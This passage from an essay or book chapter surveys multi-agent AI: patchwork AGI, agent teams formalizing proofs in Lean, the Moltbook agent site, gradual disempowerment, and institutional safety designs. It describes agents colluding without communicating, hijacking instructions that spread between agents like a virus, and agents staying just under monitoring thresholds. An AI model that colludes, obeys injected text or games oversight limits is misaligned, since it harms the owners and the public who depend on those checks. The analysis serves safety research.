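In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the American engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, described a future of "comprehensive AI services". A service does one bounded job for a customer, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge, and then stops. Drexler expected companies to automate one job after another, including the jobs involved in developing AI. Eventually customers could get a service for almost anything, or have a new one made. Together, the services would be superintelligent, even if none of them had both broad abilities and long-term goals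 of its own.

Drexler thought this would be safer than a single superintelligent agent. A program that only designs bridges has no use for power over the world, and customers can use a second program to check its drawings. But customers often want the whole job done for them, and a program that does it saves them more time than one that only gives them a plan.

The market has since moved in that direction. The leading models have broad abilities, and companies sell them as *AI agents*, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools and communicating with people or other agents. An agent with a memory, an e-mail account and a standing instruction to look after someone's savings has a task with no end point. Drexler was more accurate about AI research, which companies are automating piece by piece rather than through one program that rewrites itself.

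### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply Drexler's idea to agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They hypothesize that it may first appear as a *patchwork AGI*, a group of limited AI agents that have general intelligence together but not individually.

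The argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI models, which may answer doctoral-level questions and then fail at something easy. Agents also differ in their tools, their data and the software around the model, so one can often do what another cannot. For example, one agent might plan a financial report, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the calculations, before the first writes the summary.

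Cost also favors networks of agents. Suppose that a top model charges $1 for a job and a specialist charges 10 cents. If finding and instructing the specialist costs another $1, the top model is cheaper, but if it costs 5 cents, the specialist is cheaper. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, reduce this added cost. As it falls, agents delegate more work to one another, until the network can do everything a person can. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

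A superintelligence formed by a network of AI agents would have no clear moment of arrival. No company releases the network, so it can't be tested before release the way a new model can. Its abilities might build up slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning work to the agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

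The weakest premise is that individual agents will stay limited long enough for a patchwork of them to reach AGI before any single model does. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A network could still matter after that, because many such models would work together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organizations of people. They point out that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once. If people had to take turns, one round of a worldwide conversation would last centuries. Copies of an AI could listen to everyone at the same time, though something would still have to combine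 what they hear.

Much of this is close to challenge propagation. But Heylighen expected people to supply the needs, the values and much of the knowledge, whereas Tomašev and colleagues expect them mainly to direct and check the work. They also consider a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow tasks, such as manual work. Heylighen trusted self-organization, while Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards against it.

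### A theorem every 32 seconds

The most impressive work by teams of agents so far is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dozens of copies of its Claude model wrote it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a person, such as which part to do next. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

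The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a shared platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build it, the key idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent picks a statement that still needs a proof and adds one. Other agents can find results by searching plain-language descriptions, then reuse those results.

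This is stigmergy, since each finished theorem is a trace that prompts further work. It is also good evidence for Heylighen's view that a shared medium can coordinate agents better than conversation. But these traces are unusually reliable because Lean rejects every proof with a logical error, and hardly any other kind of work has such a checker. Without one, a job that passes through 20 agents, each of which gets its part right 98% of the time, succeeds only 67% of the time. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and sends them back for correction, the figure rises to 96%.

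It is less clear that the team could do anything that one agent could not. All its members ran the same model, so none had knowledge that the others lacked. Together they wrote about six billion tokens, which would have taken one agent almost two years at 100 tokens a second, so the team at least saved time. On a related project, researchers at Tsinghua University measured that running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

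That project concerned part of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra that describes symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 people and explain that the agents started from a blueprint. They also found a problem in one of the published arguments, and their proof avoids it by using a different argument.

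The classification is a case of distributed cognition, but humans did most of the original thinking. A hundred people found the proof over several decades, and the agents then turned it into a form that a machine could check.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more computing power than one agent, and that alone could explain why it does better. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90% on its own test of research tasks. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a public test of finding things on the web, the number of tokens explained 80% of the differences in performance.

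Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran a fairer comparison of agent teams and single agents in December 2025, giving both the same tools and token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

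The token budget explains why. If five agents share 100,000 tokens and use a quarter of them on messages, each has 15,000 left for reasoning. That is plenty if the problem divides into five parts, as the pages of a financial report do. If every step needs the whole problem, one agent with 100,000 tokens will do much better.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little or not at all once a single agent already succeeded about 45% of the time. This weakens the case for the patchwork, because it suggests that better models benefit less from teams. But the proofs in Lean show that strong models still gain from working together when a job is too big for one of them to finish quickly. Errors also multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked in parallel without checking one another, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. In this respect agents resemble the people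 in the old card experiments, who did best with a hub.

Genewein and colleagues concede that today's agent teams gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialization. They call it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. Tomašev and colleagues' argument for a patchwork AGI starts from specialization, so the present evidence supports it less well than it supports fast teams.

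### Two million agents on Moltbook

Engineers designed the mathematical teams to cooperate. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026, came closer to testing what agents do when nobody organizes them. More than 150,000 registered within three days, and the total later passed two million. Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026), one of many studies of the agents' behaviour.

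People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average, and counted a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

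The 15.3% is probably too low. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, its score is

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71 and falls in the unclassified middle range, even though no person is involved. To score below 0.5, it must post more than three quarters of the time. The upper threshold is safer, because an agent like this can score above 1 only if its posting pattern changes from week to week.

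It is less certain whether the agents influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found "interaction without influence". Agents mostly kept writing as before, whatever response they got, and no lasting leaders emerged. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, tracked 148,000 agents over a month and found partly the opposite. Those agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity on Moltbook follows many of the same statistical patterns as activity on human sites.

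However, statistical patterns are weak evidence of a society. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a network can have the short paths typical of human friendships without social life, and describes the agents' engagement as fast but shallow. An agent can also pick up a community's style without learning anything from its members.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the site's intelligence directly by posting tasks through agents that looked like ordinary members and observing what the others did.

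| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Three discussions reached the right answer |
| Simple sums, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Continue a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies gave the right number |

On the exam questions, the site scored 0.14%, while two models that many of the agents use scored 7.0% and 15.7% alone. This comparison is unfair to the agents, because the researchers asked the models for answers but only posted the questions where agents might see them. People on a discussion site would also ignore most of 2,158 exam questions from strangers. On the 35 questions that got replies, the discussions got three right and the models got five and seven, but these numbers are too small to show much.

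The sums are more informative. Agents that tried them could nearly always combine facts from several sources, but few tried. They did not need the answers and gained nothing by giving them. Moltbook therefore refutes the idea that enough connected minds will start to think together, which Russell had proposed for ten billion people. It does not refute challenge propagation, in which agents take up a problem because they benefit from solving it.

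### Collusion without a conversation

In 2025 Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors published a report on the risks of AI agents interacting. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarizes the report as saying that groups of agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same result but get in each other's way, as when two assistants tidying a shared folder each delete what looks like the other's duplicate. In a conflict, their goals clash, and bidding wars between buyers' agents can waste everyone's money. Agents that have something to gain from each other may also collude, which means cooperating at the expense of somebody outside the group.

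AI agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two online shops buy the same kettle for €20 and have 100 customers a day between them. At €40, each shop sells 50 kettles and makes €1,000. A shop that cuts its price to €35 could take all the customers and make €1,500, but if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, each makes only €750. Both programs can learn from this to keep the price at €40. Economists have seen simulated pricing programs learn this behaviour. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing software around 2017, and a study of places with two competing stations found that profit margins rose only when both had adopted it.

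In this example each program does what its owner wants, so testing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. The same is true of many cascades, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, as happened between trading programs in the flash crash of 2010. Language models add a new kind of cascade, because a text can contain instructions that hijack an agent reading it. If the hijacked agent reposts the instructions, they can spread like a computer virus. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory count that found such instructions in 2.6% of the content on Moltbook.

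It can also be hard to say who is responsible. For example, a travel assistant might hire a booking agent, which hires a payment agent, which sends a family's money to a fake hotel. The assistant chose a highly rated partner, the booking agent passed on the details it had, and the payment agent paid the account it was given. The family loses its holiday, and each company involved can blame the others.

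### When institutions no longer need people

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even without these failures, people could lose control of their future through a long series of sensible decisions to replace human work with AI.

They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them by voting, buying and protesting. The other is that none of them can run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers. Even harmful ideas need living people to spread them.

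If AI does the work, that reason disappears. Steering also becomes harder, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers, and a ruler with automated police does not have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. This can happen without any AI rebelling, as companies replace slow and expensive staff because their competitors have, and governments do the same for fear of falling behind other countries. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.

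States funded by oil are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less democratic. The United States, by contrast, gets more than four fifths of its federal revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. If that money came from a few AI companies instead, the government would have to give those companies more attention.

The argument is a serious problem for Heylighen's benevolent network, and his own offer networks show why. In the loop described earlier, Ana gets her bicycle repaired in return for teaching Chloe Spanish. If Chloe instead learns Spanish from an AI for free, Ana loses the only thing she could offer, and the network would no longer arrange her repair. Under the simple rule given earlier for challenge propagation, a link that no longer carries anything useful loses almost nine tenths of its weight in twenty rounds. The network would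 therefore cut Ana off while working as Heylighen designed it. Lenartowicz's social systems, the firms and states with goals of their own, would remain connected.

One good reply is that rich countries already spend heavily on people who do no paid work, including pensioners and the severely disabled. Norway also became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was well established before it found any. People who own shares in AI companies will have an income whether or not anyone needs their labour, and a good AI adviser could help ordinary citizens understand and defend their interests. World unemployment has not risen much so far.

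Each reply has a limit. Pensions are funded by working people who expect to need one themselves. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own about nine tenths of household-held shares. An adviser does not restore the bargaining power of someone whose work has no value. Kulveit and colleagues show that a network's past dependence on people is no reason to expect it to look after them later. They do not show that people will lose control, since voters could secure their position by law while they still have the power to do so. Heylighen's surplus of gifts could keep Ana supplied, but she would then depend on whoever gives them.

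### Courts, taxes and identity papers for agents

Some researchers nevertheless think a world of many agents would be safer than one with a single superintelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from larger groups, language, writing and institutions rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, was part of a system that held more knowledge than he did. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

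They draw support from an earlier study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, which found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 conduct something like a debate while they work, with different voices proposing, objecting and checking. Encouraging this made the models more accurate. The result suggests that argument helps thinking, but it also weakens the contrast between a society and a single machine. If one model can hold the debate by itself, a company can own the whole society and run it in one data centre.

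For safety, Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want similar roles for agents. A labour department's AI could check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's. Power would limit power, as the authors of the American constitution intended. Ruan proposes a similar separation for agents at work, in which one part of a system sets the rules, another does the job and a third judges the result. (He works for a foundation that promotes its own crypto token for this purpose.)

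Such checks need auditors that make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. Two copies of the same model would miss nearly the same 10%, and even models from different companies tend to make similar errors. Human judges also have careers, reputations and a conscience, which an agent playing the role may lack. Still, the proposal doesn't require anyone to trust any one system completely.

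Tomašev and colleagues put markets at the centre of their design. Agents would trade in a closed environment, and people would approve important actions before they reached the outside world. Small charges would discourage harmful behaviour. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 100 messages a day would pay 10 cents a day, and one that sends ten million would pay $10,000. Automatic pauses would stop cascades. But the market is only useful if it affects the outside world, and each connection that allows this is also a possible leak. Human reviewers could not keep up with millions of requests. Safety checks cost money, which gives an advantage to agents without them, and clever agents would learn to stay just below any limit that triggers a pause. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to keep some limits secret, as auditors do, although secret rules are hard for an honest trader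 to follow or challenge.

They would also give each agent an identity that nobody can forge and tie it to a legal owner. This would have helped on Moltbook, where one person could pose as a crowd. But it would not reveal whether the owner or the agent had decided what to post. A public register of everyone's agents would also greatly help a government watch its citizens.

Knowing the owner makes it possible to hold someone liable. The law already treats a company as one person, so a victim need not work out which employee was at fault, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest doing the same for groups of agents. Insurers could then charge careless owners more. Treating a company as one person works because it has assets, directors and an address. A group of agents that forms for an hour to do one job and then dissolves has no directors or address, and it has assets only if the law requires every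 participant to pay into a fund beforehand. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, adds that courts will struggle to divide the blame between those who developed a system and those who used it.

Osmond favours a design called Institutional AI, by Pierucci and colleagues. It does not try to give agents good values. Instead, a public set of rules specifies what each agent may do and what happens if it does something else, and penalties make cheating unprofitable. If cheating brings an agent a gain of Δ, the penalty S has to be larger than Δ. That is enough only if the monitors catch every offence. If they catch a fraction q, the condition becomes

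$$S > \frac{\Delta}{q}$$

If an offence gains $100 and has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $1,000 to deter it. An owner with less than that cannot pay in full and so has little to fear. Monitors are less likely to catch hidden collusion than any other offence.

Osmond argues that rules are easier to check than agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might conspire, while a regulator has to check the rules only once and then monitor a thousand agents. But monitoring agents one at a time will miss a conspiracy between two of them, so the regulator still has to check some pairs. Penalties can also stabilize almost any rule, including a bad one, as Boyd and Richerson showed for people.

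All these designs need someone to run the register, judge disputes and order the pauses. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a company, a government or the agents themselves could capture this machinery and turn it against everyone else. Dividing it among several countries would reduce that danger, but owners could then register their agents wherever the rules were weakest, as shipowners do with flags of convenience.
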